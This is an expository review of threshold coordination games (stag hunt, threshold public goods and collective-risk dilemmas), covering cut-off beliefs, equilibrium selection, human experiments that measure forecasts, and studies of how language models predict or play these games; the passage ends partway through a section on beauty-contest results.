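# What language models predict other agents will choose in threshold coordination games

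## Threshold games and the forecast each player must make

In a threshold game, a group gains something only if enough of its members take part. For example, two people in a rowing boat get nowhere unless both row, and a shaky bank survives only if enough depositors leave their money in. Players who take part give up something or put it at risk, and they often have to decide before they can see what the others do. To decide well, each player must then forecast how likely the others are to take part, or what share of them will. Game theorists call this forecast a first-order belief.

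Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and software agents, increasingly make decisions of this kind on people's behalf, such as when several agents share a budget or a pool of computing power. There is little direct evidence of what they expect people, other models, or copies of themselves to do in such games, because few researchers have asked a model for its forecast in a threshold game and then scored the answer. Most of the evidence consists of models' choices or comes from other games. Inferring a forecast from a choice requires knowing the rules of the game, and small changes in those rules matter a great deal. The theory below applies to any player, human or not, and is not by itself evidence of what models expect.

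### The stag hunt

The best-known threshold game comes from a story by Rousseau. Hunters can bring down a deer only by working together, but each is tempted to leave his post for a passing hare, which he can catch alone. *The Stag Hunt* (Skyrms, 2001) treats the story as a small model of the social contract.

In the two-player version, each hunter picks Stag or Hare without seeing the other's pick. If both pick Stag, each gets 4. A hunter who picks Stag alone gets 0. A hunter who picks Hare gets 2 whatever the other does.

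Suppose a hunter thinks the other will pick Stag with probability q. Stag then pays 4q on average, against a certain 2 for Hare, so Stag is at least as good once q reaches 1/2. That number is the cut-off belief, the lowest forecast of others' cooperation at which the risky choice pays at least as much as the safe one. The choice with the highest expected payoff given a forecast is the player's best response to it. (All of this assumes that players care about average payoffs. Somebody who dislikes risk will want a forecast above 1/2 before choosing Stag.)

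The game has two stable outcomes in which each player makes a definite choice: both hunt stag, or both hunt hare. A player who switches alone would get 2 instead of 4 in the first case, and 0 instead of 2 in the second. Game theorists call an outcome where no player gains by switching alone a Nash equilibrium. Joint Stag is the payoff-dominant equilibrium, which gives every player the highest payoff. The risk-dominant equilibrium is the one that is safer when others' choices are uncertain. In a symmetric two-player game, it can be found by working out the best choice for a player who thinks the other is equally likely to choose either option.

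With Hare worth 2, the test gives a tie, which is convenient for arithmetic but slightly unusual. Skyrms sets Hare at 3, which raises the cut-off belief to 3/4. A player at even odds then hunts hare, so risk dominance favours Hare while payoff dominance favours Stag. With Hare at 1, the cut-off falls to 1/4 and both kinds of dominance favour Stag. Lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare give the general notion, p-dominance. An equilibrium is p-dominant if each player's part in it is a best response whenever that player assigns probability p or more to the others playing theirs. Joint Stag is 1/2-dominant when Hare is worth 2, but only 3/4-dominant in Skyrms's version.

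### More hunters, higher thresholds

Now let there be N hunters, and let the hunt succeed if at least M of them pick Stag. Liu, Dalton and colleagues (2026), in *Be Careful Who You Trust*, ran this game with groups of language models, using the same payoffs of 4, 0 and 2. A player who picks Stag needs M − 1 of the other N − 1 players to do likewise. Stag is therefore worth choosing if

4 × P(at least M − 1 of the others choose Stag) ≥ 2,

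which means that the chance of success, given one's own Stag, has to be at least 1/2. Hardly anything has changed from the two-player rule. But the forecast of each single hunter and the chance of success have come apart, and a player has to work out one from the other.

If a player in a five-hunter game expects each of the other four to choose Stag independently with probability q, the number who do so follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in four tosses of a biased coin. For M = 2, only one other hunter needs to choose Stag, so the condition is 1 − (1 − q)⁴ ≥ 1/2, and q must be at least about 0.16. For M = 5, all four must choose Stag, so the condition is q⁴ ≥ 1/2, and q must be at least about 0.84.

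| Threshold M (of 5) | Stags needed from the other four | Cut-off belief about each | Average payoff of Stag at a forecast of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.16 | 3.90 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.39 | 3.28 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.61 | 1.90 |
| 5 | 4 | 0.84 | 0.52 |

A player who expects each of the others to cooperate with probability 0.6 should choose Stag when three cooperators are needed and Hare when four are. With four needed, the wrong choice loses little, because the expected payoff is 1.90 from Stag and 2 from Hare. At M = 5, choosing Stag on the same forecast loses much more.

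A requirement that everyone take part quickly becomes harder to meet as the group grows. Hume, whom Skyrms quotes, thought that two neighbours could agree to drain a meadow but that a thousand could not. With the payoffs above and a thousand people who must all take part, joining is worthwhile only for a player who thinks each of the others will join with a probability of at least roughly 0.9993.

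When M is at least 2, the only pure-strategy equilibria are everyone choosing Stag and everyone choosing Hare. If the group is split, some players can gain by switching. When the hunt succeeds, a player on Hare would get 4 instead of 2 by switching to Stag, and when it fails, a player on Stag would get 2 instead of 0 by switching to Hare.

These figures depend heavily on the assumption that the other players choose independently, and Liu and colleagues describe their binomial formula as an approximation. If the other four instead always act alike, all choosing Stag with probability q and all choosing Hare otherwise, the chance of success is q for every threshold from 2 to 5, and the cut-off belief is always 1/2. For a player among copies of a single model, this may be closer to the truth than independent choices. A forecast that "60% of them will cooperate" is therefore incomplete unless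 it specifies whether three in five will cooperate or all of them will with probability 0.6.

### When those who do not pay also benefit

In a stag hunt, a hunter who stays out gets no share of the deer, but many real group efforts also benefit people who don't contribute. A flood wall, for example, protects households that didn't help pay for it. In a threshold public goods game, players pay toward a shared benefit that is provided only if contributions reach a threshold, and everyone then receives it, including those who didn't pay. The standard version, in which each player chooses whether to pay a fixed amount, goes back to Palfrey and Rosenthal's *Participation and the Provision of Discrete Public Goods* (1984).

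Here a high chance of success is no reason to pay. If enough others are paying already, one more payment buys nothing, and if too few are, it is wasted. Paying makes a difference only when the player is pivotal, which is to say when exactly M − 1 of the others pay. Nöldeke and Peña (2020), in *Group size and collective action in a binary contribution game*, write the pivot probability for independent others as

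C(N − 1, M − 1) × q^(M−1) × (1 − q)^(N−M),

where C counts the ways of picking M − 1 payers from N − 1 people. It is zero at q = 0, climbs to a peak at q = (M − 1)/(N − 1), and falls back to zero at q = 1.

Suppose five players each receive 10 if at least three of them pay, and paying costs 2. Paying is worthwhile for a player if the chance that exactly two of the other four pay is at least 2/10. If the player forecasts that each of the others will pay independently with probability q, that chance is 6q²(1 − q)², which is at least 0.2 only when q is between about 0.24 and 0.76. At q = 0.5, the chance is 0.375, so paying 2 raises the player's expected benefit by 3.75. At q = 0.9 or q = 0.1, the chance is below 0.05, so paying raises the expected benefit by only about 0.5 and the player should keep the money.

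More optimism can therefore reduce contributions. A player's best response is to keep at a forecast of 0.1, contribute at 0.5, and keep again at 0.9. In the stag hunt, however, a higher forecast only strengthens the case for Stag.

Palfrey and Rosenthal also studied a variant in which players get their money back if the group misses the threshold. This separates two motives for not paying, because the refund removes the fear of wasting money but not the hope of a free ride. In the example above, the refund removes the lower limit, so paying is worthwhile at every forecast above zero, up to about 0.77. Players with higher forecasts still have a reason to hold back.

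The equilibria also differ from those of the stag hunt. It is still an equilibrium for nobody to pay, but when the threshold is below the size of the group, it is not an equilibrium for everybody to pay, because any one player could stop and the group would still succeed. In a group of five with a threshold of three, there are instead ten equilibria in which exactly three players pay and two free-ride, and the rules don't determine which three pay. If the players have no way to sort themselves into these roles, the best they can do is all pay with the same probability. In the better equilibrium of this kind in the example, each player pays with probability 0.76 and the group succeeds about 91% of the time. Nöldeke and Peña prove that this best symmetric outcome gets worse as the group grows and the threshold stays fixed. With a threshold of six and a cost of one fifth of the benefit, this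 equilibrium no longer exists in groups of more than 22 players.

The game works like a stag hunt again only when the threshold requires everyone to pay. Each player is then pivotal exactly when all the others pay, so more optimism about the others always makes paying more attractive.

Forecasts are therefore hard to infer from choices. Choosing Stag in the five-player hunt with M = 3 suggests a forecast above 0.39, but only if the player is best-responding, and Liu and colleagues rightly warn that inferring a belief from an action assumes the decision rule being tested. Refusing to pay in the public goods game is even harder to interpret, because it is equally consistent with expecting nobody to pay and expecting everybody to.

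A collective-risk dilemma is a threshold public goods game in which players try to prevent a loss rather than earn a gain. If they miss the target, there is a chance that everyone loses what they kept. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tests language models on a version in which six players start with 40 units each and contribute 0, 2 or 4 units to a pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool falls short of 120 units, a catastrophe wipes out all remaining savings with probability p.

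When p = 0.9, a player who pays nothing in a group that fails can expect to keep a tenth of 40, which is 4, so closing the gap is worth up to 36 units. If the player expects the others to pay 100 in total, the best response is to add the missing 20. If the player expects 80, closing the gap would take all 40 units, so paying nothing is better. If the player expects 120, the group is already safe without a contribution. Paying again makes sense only when the forecast is between 84 and just under 120, and the amount to pay falls as the forecast rises.

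Huynh and colleagues work out every equilibrium in total payments when the risk, p, is below 1. Either nobody pays, or the group pays exactly the target of 120 and no player gives more than 40p. The second outcome is possible only if p is at least 1/2, because otherwise six players giving at most 40p each cannot reach 120. At zero risk, no forecast can justify paying, so a player who pays must have some other reason.

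### Why equilibrium does not settle the forecast

Game theory can check whether players' forecasts are consistent, but in the stag hunt it does not determine which forecast they will make. In a Nash equilibrium, every player best-responds to a correct expectation of the others, and two opposite expectations meet this condition. If all the hunters expect Stag, they all choose Stag and are right, and the same holds for Hare. Morris and Shin (2000), in *Global Games*, argue more generally that where beliefs are self-fulfilling, we cannot tell which outcome will occur without an account of how the initial beliefs arose. Skyrms raises the same problem for how a group changes from hunting hare to hunting stag. Each hunter must revise a belief about the rest, and rational-choice theory as usually conceived does not explain how or why anyone would.

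Theorists have proposed ways to select one equilibrium. The obvious candidate is payoff dominance, which selects the outcome everyone prefers. But a player who prefers that outcome may still doubt that the others will choose Stag, and then has good reason to choose Hare.

The most developed argument for risk dominance adds a little uncertainty about the payoffs. In the example that Morris and Shin take from Carlsson and van Damme, investing yields θ if the other player also invests and θ − 1 if not, while staying out yields 0. When both players know θ and it lies between 0 and 1, there are two equilibria, as in the stag hunt. If each player instead sees θ with a small private error, a player whose reading is below 0 stays out whatever the other does. A player whose reading is exactly 0 sees an even chance that the other's reading is below 0 and that the other will therefore stay out, so this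 player should stay out too. That pushes the boundary a little above 0, and repeating the reasoning moves it up to 1/2. A matching argument starts from readings above 1, where investing is best whatever the other does, and moves the boundary down to 1/2. In the one remaining equilibrium, players take the risk-dominant action.

For large groups the counterpart is to treat every possible share of cooperators as equally likely and to best-respond to that. Carried over to the five-player hunt, this means giving equal weight to 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 Stags among the others. The chance of success is then 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 as M goes from 2 to 5, and the rule favours Stag at thresholds of two and three and Hare at four and five. (Liu and colleagues call universal Hare the risk-dominant outcome for every threshold above one. By this test their payoffs bear that out only for the two stricter thresholds.)

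Morris and Shin present the uniform belief as a shortcut to the outcome and concede that it does not adequately describe what players think. The argument also needs noise in the payoffs, which an experimenter removes by printing the exact payoffs in everyone's instructions. Skyrms notes evidence that people hunt stag even where it is risky.

Talking beforehand may not solve the coordination problem. Charness (2000), *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, tested the game theorist Robert Aumann's conjecture that, in a variant of the stag hunt, an agreement on the efficient outcome "conveys no information about what the players will do". The reasoning applies when a hare hunter does better if the other player hunts the stag. Each player then wants the other to choose Stag, and will promise Stag even when planning to choose Hare. When the payoff from Hare is fixed at 2, players don't have that motive, so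 a promise is more credible.

### Where a forecast can come from

A player without precedents has to forecast the others' choices by thinking about how they will reason, while they are making forecasts too. A second-order belief is a belief about what others expect, and "higher-order" covers this and every further step. Suppose that Ann, in the two-player hunt with Hare at 2, puts 0.8 on Ben choosing Stag, which is a first-order belief. She also thinks that Ben puts only 0.3 on her choosing Stag, which is a second-order belief. If Ben best-responds to 0.3, he will pick Hare, so Ann's 0.8 makes sense only if she thinks that he does not calculate this way. Second-order beliefs affect her choice only through her first-order forecast, but they can overturn that forecast. This is also why Morris and Shin expect public announcements to have an outsized effect, since anyone who hears one learns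 that the others have heard it too.

Level-k reasoning models players who follow such a chain for only a few steps. Level 0 does not reason about others at all, level 1 best-responds to level 0, level 2 to level 1, and so on. Suppose level 0 tosses a coin in the public goods game above, with five players, a threshold of three, a benefit of 10 and a cost of 2. A level-1 player is pivotal with probability 0.375 and pays. A level-2 player expects all four others to pay, so is never pivotal and keeps the money. Players at level 3 and above expect nobody else to pay, so they keep it too. In the five-player stag hunt, the same coin-tossing start leads to Stag at every level from 1 up when M = 3, and to Hare when M = 4. The outcome depends on what level 0 does as well as on the depth of reasoning. If level 0 always pays in the public goods game, level 1 already keeps the money.

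The case for such models is strongest when players first encounter a game. *Reasoning about Bounded Reasoning* (2025) argues that Nash equilibrium's assumption of correct beliefs may be wrong when players have few or no precedents. *Structural Models of Nonequilibrium Strategic Thinking* (Crawford, Costa-Gomes and Iriberri, 2012), a survey of the human evidence, reports that people's initial responses often depart systematically from equilibrium and that level-k models often predict them better. A language model given a game in a single prompt, with no history of play, is in much the same position, but the human data cannot show whether it reasons in levels.

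Players can also coordinate on a focal point, or Schelling point, which is an option they expect each other to pick because it stands out for reasons that have little to do with payoffs. Thomas Schelling asked students when and where they would try to meet a stranger in New York without communicating. The most common answer was noon at the information booth in Grand Central Terminal, though other times and places would in principle have worked as well. In the collective-risk dilemma, six players can reach 120 units in a vast number of ways, and 20 each is the one that comes to mind. Instructions can make it come to mind sooner. The basic prompt that Huynh and colleagues gave their models contains two hints at the equal split, so they also ran games with the hints removed.

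## What people expect and choose in these games

Economists have paid people to play threshold games for decades, and the results are the natural benchmark for a language model's predictions about people. Most of these experiments recorded only participants' choices. The few that also asked participants what they expected are the most useful here.

### Asking for a forecast and paying for accuracy

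The simplest way to learn what a player expects is to ask for a number, such as how many of ten other people will choose Stag. But players aren't penalized for a wrong answer, so they have little reason to think hard about it.

Experimenters therefore often pay players for accuracy using a scoring rule. A common one, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the forecast probability of Stag and the other player's choice, coded as 1 for Stag and 0 for Hare, so lower scores are better. A player who gives Stag a probability of 0.7 scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the other player picks Stag and 0.7² = 0.49 if the other picks Hare.

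Suppose the player believes the probability is 0.7. Reporting 0.7 gives an expected score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, while reporting either 0.9 or 0.5 gives 0.25. In general, a player who believes q and reports r expects a score of q(1 − q) + (r − q)². This is smallest when r equals q, so the player does best to report their true belief. If the penalty were instead the distance between report and outcome, a player who believes 0.7 would do best to report 1.

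Cash payments based on squared errors make honesty the best strategy only for players who want to maximise their average earnings. A cautious player may report a probability closer to 0.5 than the one they believe, because a report of 0.5 earns the same payment whatever happens. In *Measuring strategic-uncertainty attitudes*, Bruttel, Bulutay and colleagues (2022) used a version that avoids this problem by turning the score into a chance of winning a fixed prize. Earlier research had found that people misreport even with this version when they know the exact formula, so Bruttel and colleagues told participants only that honest answers were in their interest, and gave the details on request.

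Asking people for a forecast might also change how they play. So in *Sentiments, strategic uncertainty, and information structures in coordination games*, Szkup and Trevino ran their game first without belief questions and then with them. Their main results held both times.

### Inferring a forecast from choices

In the two-player stag hunt with Hare worth 2, a best-responding player who picks Stag must think the other player is at least 50% likely to pick Stag. The choice doesn't show how much higher the forecast is, since a player who is 51% sure and one who is 99% sure would both pick Stag.

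An experimenter can learn more by varying the safe payoff until the player switches. Suppose a player picks Stag when Hare pays 2.4 and Hare when it pays 2.8. Stag still pays 4 if it succeeds, so the player's forecast is at least 0.6 in the first game and at most 0.7 in the second. The forecast may differ between the two games, though, because the other player also sees the better safe option and may be less willing to hunt stag. Bruttel and colleagues point out that the method is precise only around the switching point. If the same player also picks Stag when Hare pays 0.4, that implies only a forecast of at least 0.1 in that game.

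In *Measuring Strategic Uncertainty in Coordination Games*, Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels (2004) used this method with 174 people in Frankfurt and Barcelona. Participants chose between a safe payoff and a group option, which paid €15 if enough members of their group chose it and nothing otherwise. The safe payoff rose from €1.50 to €15 in steps of €1.50. Groups had 4, 7 or 10 members, and a player who chose the group option needed at least a third, two thirds or all of the other members to choose it too. Participants saw no results until they had made all their choices. Another 86 people, most of them members of the high-IQ society Mensa, made similar choices on paper in Cologne for smaller stakes.

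A player might take the safe payoff because they dislike risk, not because they doubt the others. To separate these motives, the experiment also had participants choose between the same safe payoffs and a lottery with a two-thirds chance of €15. Someone who chooses a safe €7.50 over the lottery but gives up a safe €9 to rely on the group seems to think the group has a better than two-thirds chance of success.

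About 90% of participants behaved consistently, switching from the group option to the safe payoff at most once as the safe payoff rose. The table shows the averages for 33 people in Frankfurt who played in groups of ten. The last column shows the best choices for a player who cared only about average earnings, given how the others in Frankfurt chose.

| Members needed, of 10 | Highest safe payoff turned down, on average | Standard deviation | Highest safe payoff worth turning down |
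|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | €9.36 | €3.39 | €10.50 |
| 7 | €6.54 | €3.75 | €4.50 |
| 10 | €4.01 | €3.86 | none |

People responded to the threshold, but not strongly enough. They were a little too wary when the group needed four members and much too hopeful when it needed all ten. The same pattern appears once Heinemann and colleagues use the lottery choices to allow for risk aversion. When success required a third of the others, 46% of the Frankfurt participants underestimated the chance of success and 23% overestimated it. When it required all of them, 14% underestimated it and 70% overestimated it. (Heinemann and colleagues write that "most" participants underestimated success in the easy games, but 46% is not quite most.)

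The experimenters deliberately didn't ask for forecasts, so these are inferred. Some of the pattern may also be noise, because careless choices tend to land near the middle of the list of safe payoffs, which looks like pessimism when the target is easy and optimism when it is hard.

Participants also seem to have overlooked the effect of group size. Their choices hardly differed between groups of 4, 7 and 10 when the same share of the other members had to join. But when everyone had to join and the safe payoff was only €1.50, a random group of four from Frankfurt would have succeeded 37% of the time, and a random group of ten 2%.

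One explanation is that people judge whether the group will succeed without first forecasting what each member will do. In a group of four, a 60% chance that at least one of the other three joins implies a probability of about 0.26 for each of them, if they choose independently. A 45% chance that all three join implies about 0.77 for each. Both estimates of success sound reasonable, but they imply very different forecasts for the same people. For two thirds of participants, the implied chance of each other member joining rose as the game required more people to join. That alone doesn't prove inconsistency, because participants also switched at lower safe payoffs in the stricter games, and people are more willing to join when the safe payoff is lower. Heinemann and colleagues call their simulations weak evidence, but their statistical models of the choices also fit the explanation that people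 form beliefs about the group's success and not about individuals. An experimenter who wants to know a player's forecast should probably ask for both the chance that the group succeeds and the chance that each other member joins.

### Treating every number of cooperators as equally likely

These choices can be compared with the rule from the theory of global games, in which a player treats every number of cooperating others as equally likely and chooses the best response to that belief. Under this rule, the chance of success with N players and a threshold of M is 1 − (M − 1)/N. For the five-player stag hunt with a threshold of three, that is 3/5, which favours Stag.

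In the Frankfurt groups of ten, a player following this rule would switch to the safe payoff at €10.50 when the threshold was four, €6 when it was seven and €1.50 when it was ten. Heinemann and colleagues calculate that 78% of participants in Frankfurt, 65% in Barcelona and 88% in Cologne would have done better in expectation by following the rule than by choosing as they did. The rule works better as advice than as a description of what people choose. Its switching point is close to the average when the threshold is seven, but it predicts far less joining than occurred when everyone must join. It also gives a single switching point for each threshold, while participants' switching points varied.

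A more optimistic rule best predicted people's choices in an earlier experiment, reported in *The Theory of Global Games on Test* (Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels, 2004). Under this rule, each player chooses the best response to each of the others cooperating with probability 2/3. The experiment compared games in which all 15 players knew the payoffs exactly with games in which each player had a private, noisy reading of them. In theory only the games with noisy readings have a single equilibrium, but the outcomes were about equally predictable in both.

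In the five-player stag hunt, the two rules usually lead to the same choice, but they differ when the threshold is four. If each of the others chooses Stag independently with probability 2/3, the chance that at least three of the four do so is 0.59, so Stag is worth choosing. Under the equal-likelihood rule, that chance is 0.4, so Hare is better. A game with that threshold would be a good test of which rule a player is closer to.

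Two-player games also give results on the optimistic side, at least when the payoffs are clear. In the experiment by Szkup and Trevino, investing cost 18 and returned an amount θ if both players invested, while staying out paid 0. (When θ was 100 or more, investing succeeded whatever the partner did, and when it was below 0, it always failed.) Joint investment therefore pays once θ is above 18, but a player who gives the partner even odds should wait until θ reaches 36. When participants knew θ exactly, over 77% of them invested from 18 upwards. The results were very different when they had only a noisy reading of θ:

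| Standard deviation of the error in the reading | Reading at which theory says to start investing | Reading at which people started |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35.31 | 27.61 |
| 10 | 28.31 | 40.16 |
| 20 | 18.73 | 35.79 |

In separate sessions, Szkup and Trevino also measured forecasts directly by asking participants, after each choice, how likely they thought it was that their partner had invested. Participants were too optimistic about their partners with precise readings and too pessimistic with noisy ones, so their forecasts erred in the same direction as their choices. A limitation is that participants kept the same partner for 50 rounds, and the thresholds come from the last 25. But people were similarly willing to invest in a check with precise readings and a new partner in every round.

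Bruttel and colleagues asked for forecasts in an ordinary two-player stag hunt. The risky action paid €25 if the partner also chose it and €5 if not, while the safer action paid €15 or €20, so the cut-off belief was 0.6. A player who gave the partner even odds would have played safe, but 81 of 126 participants, or 64%, took the risk. At that rate of cooperation, the risk was just worth taking. (The 126 are those who gave consistent answers. The researchers excluded another 102, largely for naming a higher price for the option they had rejected than for the one they had chosen.)

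Participants' forecasts didn't fully explain how they valued the game. Bruttel and colleagues asked each participant for the smallest sum they would accept instead of playing. They compared this sum with the participant's price for a lottery with the same payoffs and odds equal to the participant's forecast. The median participant valued the game as if the better outcome were 6.5 percentage points less likely than they had said. In a market-entry game, where players do better by choosing differently from each other, the median participant valued the game as if the better outcome were about 21 points more likely than they had said. So people may not act on quite the probability they report, even when they have a reason to report it honestly.

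### When one person can spoil the result

The best-known evidence on how behaviour changes with experience comes from van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*. Groups of 14 to 16 students repeatedly chose an effort level from 1 to 7. Each student earned $0.60, plus $0.20 times the lowest effort in the group, minus $0.10 times their own effort (Crawford 1991, *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*). Each earned $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and $0.70 if everyone chose 1, but a student who chose 7 while somebody else chose 1 earned only $0.10.

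This is a stag hunt with seven levels, and the group reaches a level only if everyone chooses at least that effort. If we consider only efforts 1 and 7, choosing 7 is worthwhile when the chance that all the others choose 7 is at least 1/2. In a pair, a player needs to expect the partner to choose 7 with probability at least 1/2. In a group of 16, that probability must be at least about 0.955 for each of the other 15, if they choose independently.

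Students' efforts varied widely in the first round, but within ten rounds 72% had fallen to the lowest level. The experimenters then made effort free, which removed the risk of choosing 7, the highest level. Immediately, 84% chose 7, and 96% did by the fifth round. When the experimenters brought the cost back, 84% of students dropped to the lowest effort within five rounds, despite having just cooperated successfully. The students evidently understood the game, and Crawford attributes the collapse to their uncertainty about each other.

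When students played in pairs and kept the same partner, 90% reached the highest effort within seven rounds. Under the same payoffs, efforts drifted without a clear trend when partners changed every round. Fixed pairs may have succeeded partly because students chose high effort to encourage their partner in later rounds, regardless of what they expected the partner to choose in the current one.

In a follow-up experiment, the same researchers made payoffs depend on the group's median effort instead of its lowest, usually in groups of nine, so one cautious person could no longer lower the result for everyone. Efforts again varied in the first round, but with three minor exceptions the groups settled within five or ten rounds on the level set by their first median, whether that was high or low. Experience can therefore make people more cooperative, make them less cooperative, or keep them where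 they started, depending on how many others must cooperate for a good result.

### When people who don't pay also benefit

Groups succeed in about 40 to 60% of threshold public goods games, according to a 2000 meta-analysis by Croson and Marks. They also found, both in earlier experiments and in a new one of their own, that people contribute more when the step return is higher. The step return is the total value of the benefit to the group divided by the total contribution needed to provide it. If five players each receive 10 when three of them pay 2, the step return is 50/6, or about 8.3.

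A higher step return may lead more people to pay without making them more optimistic. If each player's benefit in this example rises from 10 to 20, the minimum chance of being pivotal that justifies paying falls from 0.2 to 0.1.

The collective-risk dilemma is hard to interpret for the same reason. Milinski and colleagues ran it in 2008 under the rules that Huynh and colleagues later gave to language models, but with euros instead of units. The money collected paid for a newspaper advertisement about climate change. Half the groups reached the target when missing it carried a 90% risk of losing their savings, and none did when the risk was 10%.

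At a 10% risk, missing the target was the better result for players' own earnings, whatever they expected of each other. A player who pays an equal share of €20 keeps €20 for certain if the group succeeds, while a player who pays nothing in a group that fails keeps €36 on average. Failures at this risk therefore don't show that people lost faith in each other as the risk fell. The failures at 90% risk are more informative, since paying nothing in a failing group then leaves a player only €4 on average. Even so, the original result doesn't show whether players doubted the others or hoped to free ride on them. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* (2018) summarises that result and uses the 90% game as its own baseline.

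In *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* (2020), groups did better when players could tell each other how they felt and how they expected the game to go. Messages had no effect on determined free riders, but they helped more cooperative players keep investing when the group had fallen behind. Perhaps some cooperative people hold back because they doubt the others, though the messages may also have worked in other ways.

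Fischbacher and Gächter (2010) offer more direct evidence on forecasts, from a repeated public goods game without a threshold. Players forecast what others would give and chose their own contributions. Contributions fell over time largely because many people tried to match what they expected from others but gave slightly less. Their forecasts then fell as they saw lower contributions. These findings may only partly carry over to threshold games, because in this game each contribution was worth the same to the group and no player was ever pivotal.

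### What a forecast of people would have to match

To predict people well, a model must first get the average rate of cooperation right for the particular game, because there is no general rate at which people cooperate. It also needs some idea of which people are playing. Small errors in the average can become large errors in the predicted chance that the group succeeds. In a game by Heinemann and colleagues, five of seven people must join and the safe payoff is €7.50. Their fitted curves imply that about 49% of people in Frankfurt would join and about 73% in Cologne. If people choose independently, a group of seven then succeeds about 21% of the time in Frankfurt and 71% in Cologne. The success rates based directly on people's choices are 13% in Frankfurt, 68% in Cologne and 83% in Barcelona.

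The forecast should also capture how much people differ. In the Frankfurt groups of ten, when success required everyone to join, the standard deviation of the highest safe payoff people turned down was €3.86, almost as large as the average of €4.01. Some participants took even the smallest safe payoff, while others turned down much larger ones to join. A model that describes one typical person may predict the average correctly but miss this variation. Asking the model how many of 100 people would join in each version of the game would show whether its forecast includes the variation.

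Stakes and thresholds are a harder test, because a model has to predict how people actually respond to them, not how they should. A model that assumes everyone best-responds would predict that almost nobody joins when all ten are needed, and would underestimate people's willingness to try. The choice of games also matters. In 43% of the games that Heinemann and colleagues studied, the outcome was predictable with an error rate below 5% across all three cities, usually because success was almost certain or almost impossible. A model could do well on those games with only a rough approximation of human behaviour. Games with less certain outcomes are a better test. In those, even estimates based on the Frankfurt participants always missed the actual chance of success in Cologne by more than five percentage points.

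Finally, the forecast should depend on how much experience people have with the game. If a model receives only the rules, its forecast should be compared with people's choices in the first round, before they have seen what others do. For the students in the minimum-effort game, a good first-round forecast is a wide range of efforts. A good forecast for the tenth round is mostly the lowest effort in a large group, but mostly the highest in fixed pairs.

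## How models forecast people

Researchers do not appear to have published a study in which they ask a language model to predict how many people will choose Stag, or how many will pay toward a threshold public good, and then score the prediction against what people did. They have had models play many stag hunts, but they ask for a move rather than a forecast. The prompt in *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (2025) tells the model to act as a human player for ten rounds and to return its thoughts and an action. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026), a benchmark by Affonso, includes two stag hunts with cut-off beliefs of 2/3 and 3/4, but compares the models' own cooperation rates with those of humans.

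When a model plays the part of a person, its choices might show what it expects people to do, or just what the prompt writer expects. In *LLMs as Policy-Agnostic Teammates* (2025), models stand in for people in a stag hunt, and a single added line such as "You are risk averse" sets how cautious the model is meant to be.

### Predicting one-shot games

*Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) comes closest to a direct test. It used about 93,000 human decisions from 2,416 one-shot games with two players and two options. The games fell into 12 types, including the stag hunt.

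For each game, the researchers gave a model the rules and an unfinished answer, and recorded the probability it assigned to each option as the next word. They then correlated these probabilities with the share of people who had chosen each option. Each pair of models consisted of a base model, trained only to continue text, and an aligned version, trained further to follow instructions and give answers that people approve of.

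The aligned model predicted people's choices better than its base model in 57 of 71 pairs across all the games, and in 60 of 71 in the stag hunts. Base models did better once a game had a history. In bargaining, for example, aligned models were better in 61 comparisons and base models in 32 in the first round, but from the second round on, base models were better in 82 and aligned models in 4.

For a first-round forecast in a stag hunt, the aligned version of a model is probably the better choice. But a correlation between forecasts and people's choices doesn't show how accurate the forecasts are, because it stays the same if every forecast is too high by the same amount. Suppose 30%, 50% and 70% of people choose Stag in three games, and a model forecasts 50%, 70% and 90%. The correlation is 1, but every forecast is 20 points too high. If Stag is the better choice in the middle game only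 when the other player is more than 60% likely to choose it, a player who relies on the forecast will choose Stag when Hare is better.

Shapira and colleagues think aligned models do well on one-shot games because both the models' predictions and people's choices in these games lean toward equilibrium. This explanation fits stag hunts poorly. For games with two stable outcomes, the study uses the mixed equilibrium, in which each player randomises so as to leave the other indifferent. In a two-player stag hunt, each player then chooses Stag with a probability equal to the cut-off belief, which is 1/2 when Hare pays 2 and 3/4 when it pays 3. Stag hunting therefore becomes more common in the mixed equilibrium as Hare pays more, while real people become less willing to risk it. A model that followed this equilibrium closely would get the effect of the safe payoff backwards.

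The standard prompt also puts the model in the participant's place, so the probability could reflect the model's own inclination rather than a forecast of someone else's choice. When Shapira and colleagues instead asked what a human would do in bargaining and negotiation, base models' lead was almost unchanged. The wording may matter little, but they didn't repeat this check on the one-shot games.

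### Guessing what others will guess

The beauty contest is the usual test of how deeply a player expects others to reason. Each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average wins. If level-0 players pick at random, their average is 50. A level-1 player best-responds with two-thirds of that, about 33. A level-2 player picks about 22, and a level-3 player about 15. At higher levels the picks shrink toward 0, which is the equilibrium when any real number in the range is allowed.

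In *Strategizing with AI*, Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues (2025) gave five models the conditions of 16 earlier experiments with people and collected 50 answers from each model in each condition. In the classic version of the game, played by 18 undergraduates from various faculties, the human average was 36.7. The models' averages ranged from 2.8 for Llama 4 Maverick to 22.2 for GPT-4o mini, with a mean of 15.6. A later paper by Teo puts the models at around 18. Alekseenko and colleagues conclude that models treat their competitors as more sophisticated than human players do.

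That is a fair comparison of models with human players, but it doesn't show that the models' forecasts are wrong. The best guess against these students was two-thirds of their average of 36.7, or about 24.5, so GPT-4o mini's 22.2 was nearly ideal. We can recover a player's forecast of the average by dividing their guess by two-thirds, assuming that the player best-responds and ignoring the small effect of their own number on the average. The table does this for three of the conditions.

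| Forecast average implied by the guesses of | Half the average, mixed undergraduates | Two-thirds, mixed undergraduates | Two-thirds, first-year economics students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 25.4 | 24.3 | 30.8 |
| GPT-4o | 40.8 | 33.0 | 39.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 39.2 | 33.4 | 35.6 |
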